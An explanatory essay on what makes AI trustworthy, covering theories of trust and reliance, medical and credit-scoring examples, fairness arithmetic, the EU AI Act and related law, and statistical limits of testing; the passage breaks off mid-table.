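A good record shows only that a system has performed well. According to the research that Lee and See review, trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile, and trust based on understanding an agent's motives survives better than trust based on its reliability alone.

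*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds that trust always concerns a particular contract, meaning any stated expectation, such as "patients who need intensive care will rank in the top tenth" or "patients who speak no English will not rank lower for that reason". A person trusts a model with a contract if she believes the model can meet it and accepts the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact meet it. The hospital tool might meet the expectation about intensive care but not the one about language.

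Even "I trust it to be correct" needs to be made more specific. Suppose the tool ranks 95 per cent of adults correctly but only 60 per cent of children, and one patient in ten is a child. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent. A nurse who knows only this figure cannot tell which rankings to doubt. If she learns that the tool is less accurate for children, she can anticipate its mistakes, even though its accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness means having such patterns available, and that even a model no better than chance overall becomes more useful once people know where it succeeds.

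They call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring how much the nurses trust the tool, making the tool worse, for example by scrambling some of its rankings, and measuring again. If trust falls, it was at least partly warranted. If it stays the same because the screens look professional and the manufacturer is famous, it was unwarranted, even if the original tool was excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust, since people can arrive at the right level of trust for the wrong reasons. This does no harm while the tool remains good, but the nurses would keep trusting it if it got worse.

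### Reliance, and the people behind the machine

Some philosophers think all this describes reliance rather than trust. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed and not just disappointed. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks to tell the time. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had made no commitment to them.

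Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, concludes that nobody should trust AI, because trust is a relation between peers and software is not a peer. Mark Ryan concedes that people can trust AI in a purely rational sense, where trusting means calculating that someone will probably perform. But he calls this reliance rather than trust, since a machine has no feelings towards anyone and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Joshua Hatherley applies the argument to medicine and warns that trust between patients and doctors may weaken if patients have to rely on machines for medical decisions.

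The objection matters in practice because if a hospital describes the tool as making decisions and deserving trust, a patient harmed by a wrong ranking may find that everyone blames the tool. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, point out that treating AI systems as moral agents hides their developers' responsibility and may help developers deny it.

One reply is that a thinner notion of trust is enough. Lee and See's definition mentions neither promises nor betrayal, and a hospital can use it to find out whether its nurses depend on the tool too much or too little. Jacovi and colleagues nearly accept the objection, since they reserve "trust" for systems to which users attribute intentions and say that the rest can be treated as reliance. However, the thin notion makes it easy to forget about benevolence and integrity. If the hospital adjusted the tool to favour patients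 whose treatment earns it more money, the tool would perform its task reliably, but patients would still have reason to feel betrayed.

They would feel betrayed by the hospital, which suggests another reply. Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, go further and assess the machine and the organisation that runs it as one system. (Mayer co-wrote the 1995 definition.) Benevolence then depends on how far this system takes account of people's interests, and integrity on how far it respects legal and social norms. In their example, a bank's AI favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who disapprove may consider the system benevolent towards them but low in integrity.

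This reply assigns responsibility correctly, but good people can still deploy a bad tool. In the pneumonia project described earlier, the doctors and researchers were competent and meant well, but their network would have sent asthmatic patients home. If they had deployed it, a patient who trusted them would have been right about their motives but still in danger. Trust in people therefore needs to include a belief that they have checked the machine properly, and the patient needs some evidence that they have.

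### Evidence of trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that organisations should aim to be trustworthy and to demonstrate it, rather than aim to increase trust. More trust is an improvement only if those who are trusted deserve it. If a hospital's publicity campaign persuades patients to trust a poor tool, the patients are worse off. O'Neill also thinks that disclosing information is not enough, and that it has to be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable so that people can check what they are told.

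Much research on AI has pursued the aim she rejects. Duenser and Douglas examined 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI, and 108 of them linked it to transparency and explainability. Many assumed that explanations build trust, with little evidence about when they do. Transparency may even reduce the need for trust, because people who can see what a system is doing take less risk.

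The statistician David Spiegelhalter turned O'Neill's argument into a programme of testing. In his conference talk *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), which he developed into *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020), he asks whether we can trust the claims people make about a system and whether we can trust the claims the system produces. For the hospital tool, the first kind includes the manufacturer's statement that it is 91.5 per cent accurate, and the second includes an output such as "This patient has a 30 per cent chance of needing intensive care."

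A system's stated probabilities can be wrong even when its accuracy is good. If the hospital tool gives 200 patients a probability of 30 per cent, about 60 of them should turn out to need intensive care. Statisticians call probabilities that pass this check calibrated. Spiegelhalter compared several methods of predicting who survived the *Titanic*, using records of 1,309 people aboard. A simple decision tree gave the correct outcome for 80.6 per cent of the test passengers, and a random forest for 79.9 per cent. But the tree's probabilities were well calibrated, while the forest's were far too confident. A nurse who has to choose between two patients needs the probabilities as well as the accuracy figure.

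For claims about a system, Spiegelhalter proposes four phases of evaluation that correspond to those of drug development.

| Phase | Drugs | Algorithms | The hospital tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety in first tests on people | Performance on stored cases | Compare its rankings with what happened to past patients |
| 2 | Early evidence of benefit and the best way to use the drug | Comparison with human experts, and tests with users | Have nurses and the tool rank the same cases |
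| 3 | Randomised trial against existing treatment | Controlled trial of its impact in the field | Let chance decide which teams use the tool, and compare how their patients fare |
| 4 | Monitoring for long-term side effects after sale | Monitoring for problems in routine use | Record near misses and watch for changes |

Phase 2 often shows that the standard of comparison is itself unreliable. When evaluators assessed Mycin, an early medical program, in the 1970s, they judged more than 30 per cent of its decisions unacceptable, and more than 30 per cent of the clinicians' decisions too.

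A trial of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, published in 1992, shows what phase 3 can add. Researchers randomly assigned 40 junior emergency doctors to work as usual, fill in a form with an initial diagnosis, or use the form with the computer program, in some cases with feedback on their own performance. The trial lasted 29 months and covered more than 5,000 patients. The program was clumsy and only 64 per cent accurate, and its diagnoses of appendicitis were right less than half the time. Doctors used it for half of their patients, the result arrived in time for only 39 per cent, and it very rarely corrected a wrong initial diagnosis. Yet for patients with non-specific abdominal pain, admissions and operations fell by more than 45 per cent.

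Spiegelhalter attributes the benefit to a change of culture. The forms and the computer encouraged junior doctors to commit themselves to a diagnosis, and the doctors recognised harmless pain more often. The claim that introducing the program reduces unnecessary surgery was therefore well supported, even though the program's own claims, such as "this patient has appendicitis", were untrustworthy. Tests on stored cases would probably have led the hospital to reject the program. Such tests can also make a harmful program look good, as they did with the pneumonia network.

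### Whether a good record can replace understanding

None of the four phases requires anyone to understand how a system works. Whether that is acceptable is the main dispute in this field.

Writing about computer simulations in 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended relying on opaque processes. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but according to their computational reliabilism, people may still be justified in believing its results if the process is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from outside the process, and they list four sources: verification and validation methods, checks on whether results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

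In 2019, Alex John London similarly argued that if careful evidence about outcomes is good enough for drugs, medicine should not demand more of an algorithm. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use harmful treatments.

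Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add an argument against basing trust on explanations. Suppose the hospital attaches a second program to its tool to display the factors behind each ranking. Staff now need a reason to believe the display is faithful, since it may leave out variables that mattered. Adding a third program to check the second raises the same problem. At some point they have to accept a process because it is reliable, so they might as well have done so at the beginning. This argument is strong against explanations that a separate program produces afterwards, but much weaker against a model like Caruana's, where the curves that doctors read are the calculation itself.

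Critics of reliabilism answer that a track record is a good guide only while conditions stay the same. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a user who trusts a model because of its results has to assume that the test data were accurate and representative, that the process behind the data has hardly changed since, and that the measure of success captures the contract she cares about. Suppose a nearby children's hospital closes, and the share of emergency patients who are children rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The tool's accuracy drops from 91.5 to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81 per cent, although the tool itself has not changed. To predict this drop, managers would need to know that the tool is less accurate for children. If they knew only the overall figure, they would discover the drop through the tool's errors on patients.

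A reliabilist can fairly reply that the managers should have broken the record down by age and kept monitoring it. That would deal with changes that somebody thought to look for. But the asthma problem was different, because using the network would itself have changed the conditions its good results depended on.

The comparison with drugs weakens the arguments of some people who use it. Doctors accept lithium because researchers gave it to some patients and not to others and compared the outcomes, which tested what a doctor does when she prescribes it. The pneumonia network had only a score on old records. A drug also stays chemically the same, and human bodies change slowly, while a hospital can change its software, its patients and its admission rules within a year. So the comparison would justify the hospital in using its opaque tool if the tool had passed a controlled trial in a similar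 setting and someone continued to monitor it. Accuracy on stored records, which is what sellers can most easily provide, would not be enough.

The critics also object that the people affected by a decision deserve reasons for it. A man who has waited six hours asks why others went ahead of him, and the nurse replies that the tool is right 91.5 per cent of the time. Even if that is true, he cannot find out whether somebody typed his age as 37 instead of 73, or object if the ranking used his postcode.

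An experienced nurse may act on a hunch she cannot explain, but unlike an opaque tool, she can listen to a patient's objections and look at him again. Older programs show that a machine can offer something similar. GLADYS, a system for diagnosing stomach pain that Spiegelhalter describes, started from a score of −8 for a peptic ulcer, because 30 per cent of patients had one. In his example, it added 28 points for evidence such as pain that food relieves, and subtracted 12 for evidence against an ulcer, such as symptoms that began less than a year ago. The total of 8 corresponded to a probability of 68 per cent. A patient who had been ill for three years could see that the program had the wrong duration and have it corrected.

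Durán and Jongsma grant part of this objection. They think reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but does not by itself justify her in acting on it, and she still has to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. The man in the waiting room therefore has a claim to an explanation that the tool's accuracy cannot satisfy, and in some places the law gives him a right to one. But a clear explanation does not show that a tool is reliable. The logistic regression in the pneumonia project could have produced a clear reason for sending an asthmatic patient home. The hospital owes its patients a tool that works and also owes this man an account of his own case, and it needs separate evidence for each.

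### What the public thinks

Pollsters ask people about AI even though most never see a trial report or a calibration check. The answers concern several different things. For example, a patient may think the hospital's tool works, distrust the company that sells it, and have no opinion of the regulator that approved it.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analyses provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 country samples whether AI is good or bad for humanity. When respondents were sorted into eleven groups by their other values, the share with a favourable view ranged from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer. The question concerns AI in general and does not mention trust, so a favourable answer does not show that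 a respondent would let AI decide who sees a doctor first.

According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84 per cent of AI experts expect AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44 per cent of US adults. The experts know more about how the systems perform, but many also earn their living from AI.

The wording of a survey question about AI companies can change what it measures. In its daily question on the leaders of AI companies (2026), YouGov asked, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" The answers concern a few executives, so they cannot show whether people trust the products. Although respondents were asked to rate trustworthiness, their answers measure how much they trust these leaders.

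The best recent figures are for trust in regulators. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May 2026, and asked how much they trust the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The median share was 43 per cent for China, 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU. In half of the countries, people trusted their own government more than any of these. About eight in ten adults in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. A year earlier, the EU had come first and China last, but those results came from a different set of 25 countries, so the change in ranking does not show that anyone changed their mind.

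Pew also found that people who view a country or bloc favourably are more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Peru, 57 per cent of people who view China positively trust it to do so, compared with 26 per cent of those who view it negatively. Both groups were judging the same regulator, so the quality of its work cannot explain the difference. Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if it would change when the thing trusted got better or worse, and much of the trust Pew measured probably would not.

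High trust in AI can come from distrust of people. Flanders and Nungsari describe how AI might appeal to people who consider human institutions corrupt or biased, although they cannot tell from their data how common this is. A patient who believes that the nurses are prejudiced might welcome the hospital's ranking tool without knowing anything about it. Another patient, whom the same hospital once treated badly, might reject the tool while knowing just as little about it.

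## Lists of requirements for trustworthy AI and the laws built on them

Someone who applies for a loan usually can't examine the model that scores her, and she can't judge that model from her opinion of AI in general. Governments and standards bodies have therefore drawn up lists of the qualities a system needs before anyone should rely on it. Since 2024, the European Union and South Korea have turned parts of these lists into law.

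### Four lists

An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and it set out seven requirements for trustworthy systems. That year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, which it revised in 2024.

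In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) instead defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and gives examples of qualities that may matter, depending on the product and its use.

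| Quality | EU group | OECD | NIST | ISO's examples | Is there an agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Yes | Under robustness | Yes | Yes | For many tasks |
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Under reliability | Yes | For some models and disturbances |
| Safety and security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some failures and attacks |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only lists of what to disclose |
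| Explanation of results | Under transparency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Under human rights | Yes | Yes | For some kinds of leak |
| Fairness | Yes | Under human rights | Yes | No | Several, which can conflict |
| Human control | Yes | Under human rights | No separate item | Yes | No |
| Benefit to society and the environment | Yes | Yes | No separate item | No | For energy use, but not for well-being |

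All four lists include robustness, safety, security, transparency, accountability and privacy. Fairness is missing from ISO's examples, although a stakeholder could still expect it. Only the EU group and the OECD treat the good of society and the environment as part of trustworthiness, so a system that works as promised but wastes a lot of electricity would count as less trustworthy only under their lists.

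The lists also differ in how their items combine. The EU group expects a system to meet all seven requirements. NIST expects organisations to balance the characteristics, and notes that they rarely all apply. But it also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because a company that gives up some privacy to gain accuracy may be weakening the characteristic that limits the system's overall trustworthiness.

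Engineers know how to count a model's errors, but none of the four lists includes a limit on how many are acceptable. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. The EU group's 2020 assessment list turns its requirements into a checklist that developers and users of AI fill in about their own systems.

### From principle to threshold in a credit model

Suppose a bank wants to show that its model for predicting loan defaults is fair. It has to turn the principle of fairness into a number that someone can check, making a value judgement at every step.

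| Step | What the bank settles on | The value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "Unfair bias must be avoided", in the EU group's words | Which differences in treatment are unfair |
| Requirement | People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group | Why this matters more than, say, equal approval rates, and which groups to compare |
| Measurement | The share of people who would repay but whom the model flags as likely defaulters | What counts as a default, and what to assume about people the bank refused |
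| Cut-off for lending | Refuse anyone with a predicted risk above one third | Whose losses count, and for how much |
| Permitted gap | At most two percentage points between groups | How much unequal treatment is tolerable |

NIST uses ISO's definition of accuracy, which is closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", so somebody has to decide which values to accept before accuracy in credit can be measured. Lenders commonly treat a loan as in default when a payment is 90 days late. A lender that counted every missed payment would record more defaults, probably many of them among people with irregular wages. The bank also has no repayment records for the people it turned down, so any figure it uses for them is an estimate. As in the pneumonia project, past decisions have shaped the data.

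The cut-off depends on costs. If a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €2,000, lending to someone with default risk p pays when

1,000 × (1 − p) > 2,000 × p

which means that p must be below one third. This rule counts only the bank's money. If the bank also counted €1,000 of harm to each person it wrongly refused, the cut-off would rise to one half. If it instead counted €1,000 of harm to each borrower who ended up in debt collection, the cut-off would fall to one quarter. Statisticians can work out each of these figures, but they can't tell the bank whose harm to include.

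The draft European standard on bias lets companies decide much of what counts as bias. According to StandICT.eu's summary of the draft, *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, its scope includes bias that the system's provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. A bank that accepted a certain difference between groups might therefore not have to treat it as bias, unless another rule required it to.

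### When fairness requirements conflict

Even a well-intentioned bank cannot always satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would default. Its model has the same precision in both groups (70 per cent of the people it flags would default) and the same miss rate (it fails to flag 30 per cent of the defaulters).

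| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would default, and the model flags them | 140 | 280 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, but the model flags them | 60 | 120 |
| Precision | 140/200 = 70% | 280/400 = 70% |
| Miss rate | 60/200 = 30% | 120/400 = 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 60/800 = 7.5% | 120/600 = 20% |

A creditworthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A, even though the bank can truthfully say that a flag means the same risk in both groups.

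Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published the general relation in 2017, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper about tools that predict reoffending:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-alarm rate, p the share of the group that would default, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms on average. Multiplying the two gives false alarms as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who would repay, gives the FPR. This is 0.25 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 7.5 per cent for group A and 0.667 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 20 per cent for group B.

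So if two groups default at different rates, a model with equal precision and equal miss rates for both must have unequal false-alarm rates. The only useful exception is a model that raises no false alarms. If the bank required a false-alarm rate of 7.5 per cent and a precision of 70 per cent in both groups, the miss rate in group B would be about 74 per cent, so the bank would lend to 295 of that group's 400 defaulters.

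The formula does not show which of the three rates the bank should allow to differ between the groups, or that the gap has to be large. If the bank used better data to raise the precision to 90 per cent in both groups with the same miss rates, the false-alarm rates would be about 1.9 and 5.2 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 12.5 percentage points to about 3. The formula also does not show that the default rates are fair or fixed. If group B defaults more often partly because lenders charge it higher interest, the arithmetic still holds, but a bank that treats the 40 per cent as fixed is partly measuring the effect of its own industry's interest rates.

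Other tests would give different results for the same model. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators have long treated a selection rate below four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of discrimination. The bank approves 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, a ratio of 0.75, so its model would fail this test while passing the one on precision.

Fairness can also conflict with privacy, because the bank needs to know which groups people belong to before it can compare those groups. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets companies use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must not pass the data on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A small lender may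 well decide that it is easier not to check for bias.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes many such requirements legally binding. It bans a few practices and places detailed duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider of a credit model must manage its risks, use suitable and sufficiently representative data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs. The provider must also give the deployer clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

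Most of the expert group's seven requirements are recognisable here. Benefit to society and the environment was left mainly to voluntary codes. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that anyone who uses a system to evaluate creditworthiness must also assess its impact on fundamental rights beforehand. Breaches of these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

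The Act doesn't give a figure for "appropriate" accuracy, and a single figure for credit models, lifts and exam-marking software would make little sense. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. The provider of a credit model can then declare that the model conforms after an internal check, without bringing in an outside body.

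The standards are late. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. To speed up the work, they allowed drafts approved in a public consultation to skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

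The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it took legal effect on 14 October. It covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its arrangements for governance, documentation and control over a product's life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything," but a bank could follow it perfectly and still not know whether a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent is acceptable.

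The standards most relevant to the credit model's problems were still unfinished in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, data quality and cybersecurity among those under development. CEN and CENELEC have approved documents on data quality and the treatment of bias, but *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of these bodies, points out that the documents do not have the status of standards.

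The EU also postponed the duties themselves, saying that the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for credit scoring and other uses on the Act's list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

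This is a fair reason for a delay, because a company can't easily prepare for requirements that nobody has yet spelled out. But the new dates also widen an exemption. A system already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, except that public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A private bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could keep it outside these duties for years by not changing its design significantly.

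People also disagree about who should write the standards. Engineers on a technical committee can define a robustness test, but a definition of unacceptable bias affects people's rights, and few of those people have the time or money to help write it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is. The Commission replied that it reviews finished standards before giving them legal effect. This review lets the Commission reject a bad standard, but it doesn't give the people affected, such as borrowers refused a loan, a say in the draft.

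### What a refused applicant can demand

European applicants already have rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions where a contract requires them, the law permits them or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can then normally put their own case, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

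Credit agencies used to get around this easily. SCHUFA, the largest in Germany, calculates a score and sends it to a bank, which decides on the loan. When a refused applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained its method only in outline, treated the rest as a trade secret, and argued that it had made no decision about her. The bank could not have told her much either, since it had not calculated the score.

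In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this division of labour. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Because the ruling depends on how the score is used in practice, Article 22 still applies when a bank employee signs the decision but simply follows the score.

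In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had rated her finances as too weak. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be sufficient. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with €200 more in monthly income. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

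The rulings let individuals find errors such as a wrong address or someone else's debt, even if an opaque model is hard to explain accurately. They are less useful against the kind of unfairness in the two-group example. A creditworthy applicant from group B could receive a correct explanation about her income and savings without learning that people like her face a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, because discovering that rate requires the records of many applicants.

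### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust took effect in January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and energy, and lists loan screening among the decisions that may seriously affect people's rights. Operators must tell users that they are dealing with such a system, manage its risks and arrange human supervision. They must also prepare an explanation of the system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as is technically feasible.

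That last condition benefits operators of opaque models, because they have to explain less when a system is harder to explain. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. The law also provides support for the AI industry, an aim reflected in the first half of its title, and its drafters hoped that people who trusted AI would use it more.

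American policy has moved away from the earlier lists. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in its title, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Both parties had accepted the word "trustworthy", since Trump himself signed an order on trustworthy AI in the federal government in December 2020, but they disagree about what it covers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework.

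NIST had not released a new version by August 2026. Its website still displayed the 2023 text and listed the revision as in progress, so it is too early to say what will happen to the characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed". NIST could delete the phrases the White House objects to and still keep a requirement to compare error rates between groups.

Companies are among the framework's strongest defenders. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association joined software firms and other trade groups in asking the government to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They valued its common language and its voluntary, flexible approach, and said companies had invested heavily in using it. Companies can more easily support a list that lets them choose their own metrics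 and thresholds than one that sets limits.

The administration also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. NIST later did the same with the related consortium of companies and universities. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the renamed group will still work on risks, bias in generative tools, and chemical and biological security, so its work has changed less than the new name suggests. In August 2026, NIST also published a draft method for evaluating AI, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a way for organisations to design their own tests instead of all using the same one. Some US states have passed their own AI laws, including audit requirements.

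### Criticisms of the lists and laws

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, attacked its guidelines in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* as soon as they appeared. He called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies organise debates about ethics to look responsible and delay regulation. The group had 52 members, many of them from industry, and by his count only four were ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members had the phrase removed, and the final text used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger also considered the idea of trustworthy AI nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. Even so, he thought the guidelines were the best the world had at the time.

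Later events partly weaken his criticism. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, and five years later the EU passed a law that adopted much of their content. It prohibits certain kinds of social scoring and fines offenders. But it exempts military uses, so it does not resolve his objection about weapons. His criticism applies better to self-assessment, because a company can fill in a checklist about its own product and show it to customers even if no one has tested the product.

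Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford make a different objection in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argue that the Act treats a system as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable, although these are separate questions. The Act requires the provider to reduce risks until it judges the remaining ones acceptable. In the credit case, the bank that built the model would make that judgement, while the creditworthy people it refuses would bear much of the harm. Those people might reasonably distrust the model even if the bank found its remaining risks acceptable.

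A defender of the Act can reply that a regulator has to decide whether a product may be sold and cannot wait until everyone trusts it. Aviation authorities also work with acceptable risk, and passengers are better off for it. This reply works where people broadly agree on the harm to avoid, such as plane crashes, but it is weaker for credit, where the parties disagree about which errors matter most. Calling the approved model "acceptable under the Act" would be more accurate than calling it trustworthy, and applicants could still ask for whom it is acceptable.

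Human oversight is the vaguest of the main duties. Under Article 14 of the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat oversight as a requirement for every high-risk system, so a bank can't avoid the high-risk category by putting an employee between the model and the customer. It is unclear, however, how well that employee must perform. A credit officer who handles 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If she never overrides the model that day, she may be approving its mistakes, or it may have made none.

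Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded from research on human judgement that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He warned that human oversight can then make a faulty system look legitimate. The Omnibus has not helped, because it replaced the duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI with a duty to take measures to support their learning, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge.

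The bank could measure the officer's oversight by slipping 50 applications with deliberately wrong scores into her queue and counting how many she catches, and a regulator could set a minimum. Article 14 does not require such a test. The European standard on human oversight might require one, but it is still a draft.

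## What testing can show about a system

Suppose the bank slips 50 wrong scores into its credit officer's queue and she catches all of them. The bank would like to conclude that she will also catch the wrong scores in her ordinary work. Software testers reason the same way. They count the failures in a sample of cases, calculate from that count how high the true failure rate could be, and assume that the cases in use will be similar. The calculation is simple, though it takes many cases to show that failures are rare. Most disputes about testing AI are about whether the cases in use will in fact resemble the ones tested.

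### The rule of three

Let p be the true probability that a system fails in a single trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run does not show that p is zero, because a small p would usually produce a clean run too. But testers can reject every value of p that would have made the run very unlikely, by convention less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

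(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a series of n trials produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 catches in a row, the credit officer's true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. In a long series of trials, one failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

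*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent, if they were as dangerous as human drivers, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Safer cars would need even longer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so by the same rule about 4 million miles without an injury would show that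 the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

The same arithmetic applies at a different scale to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks for someone. Suppose an agent does ten million tasks a day.

| Clean trials before release | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
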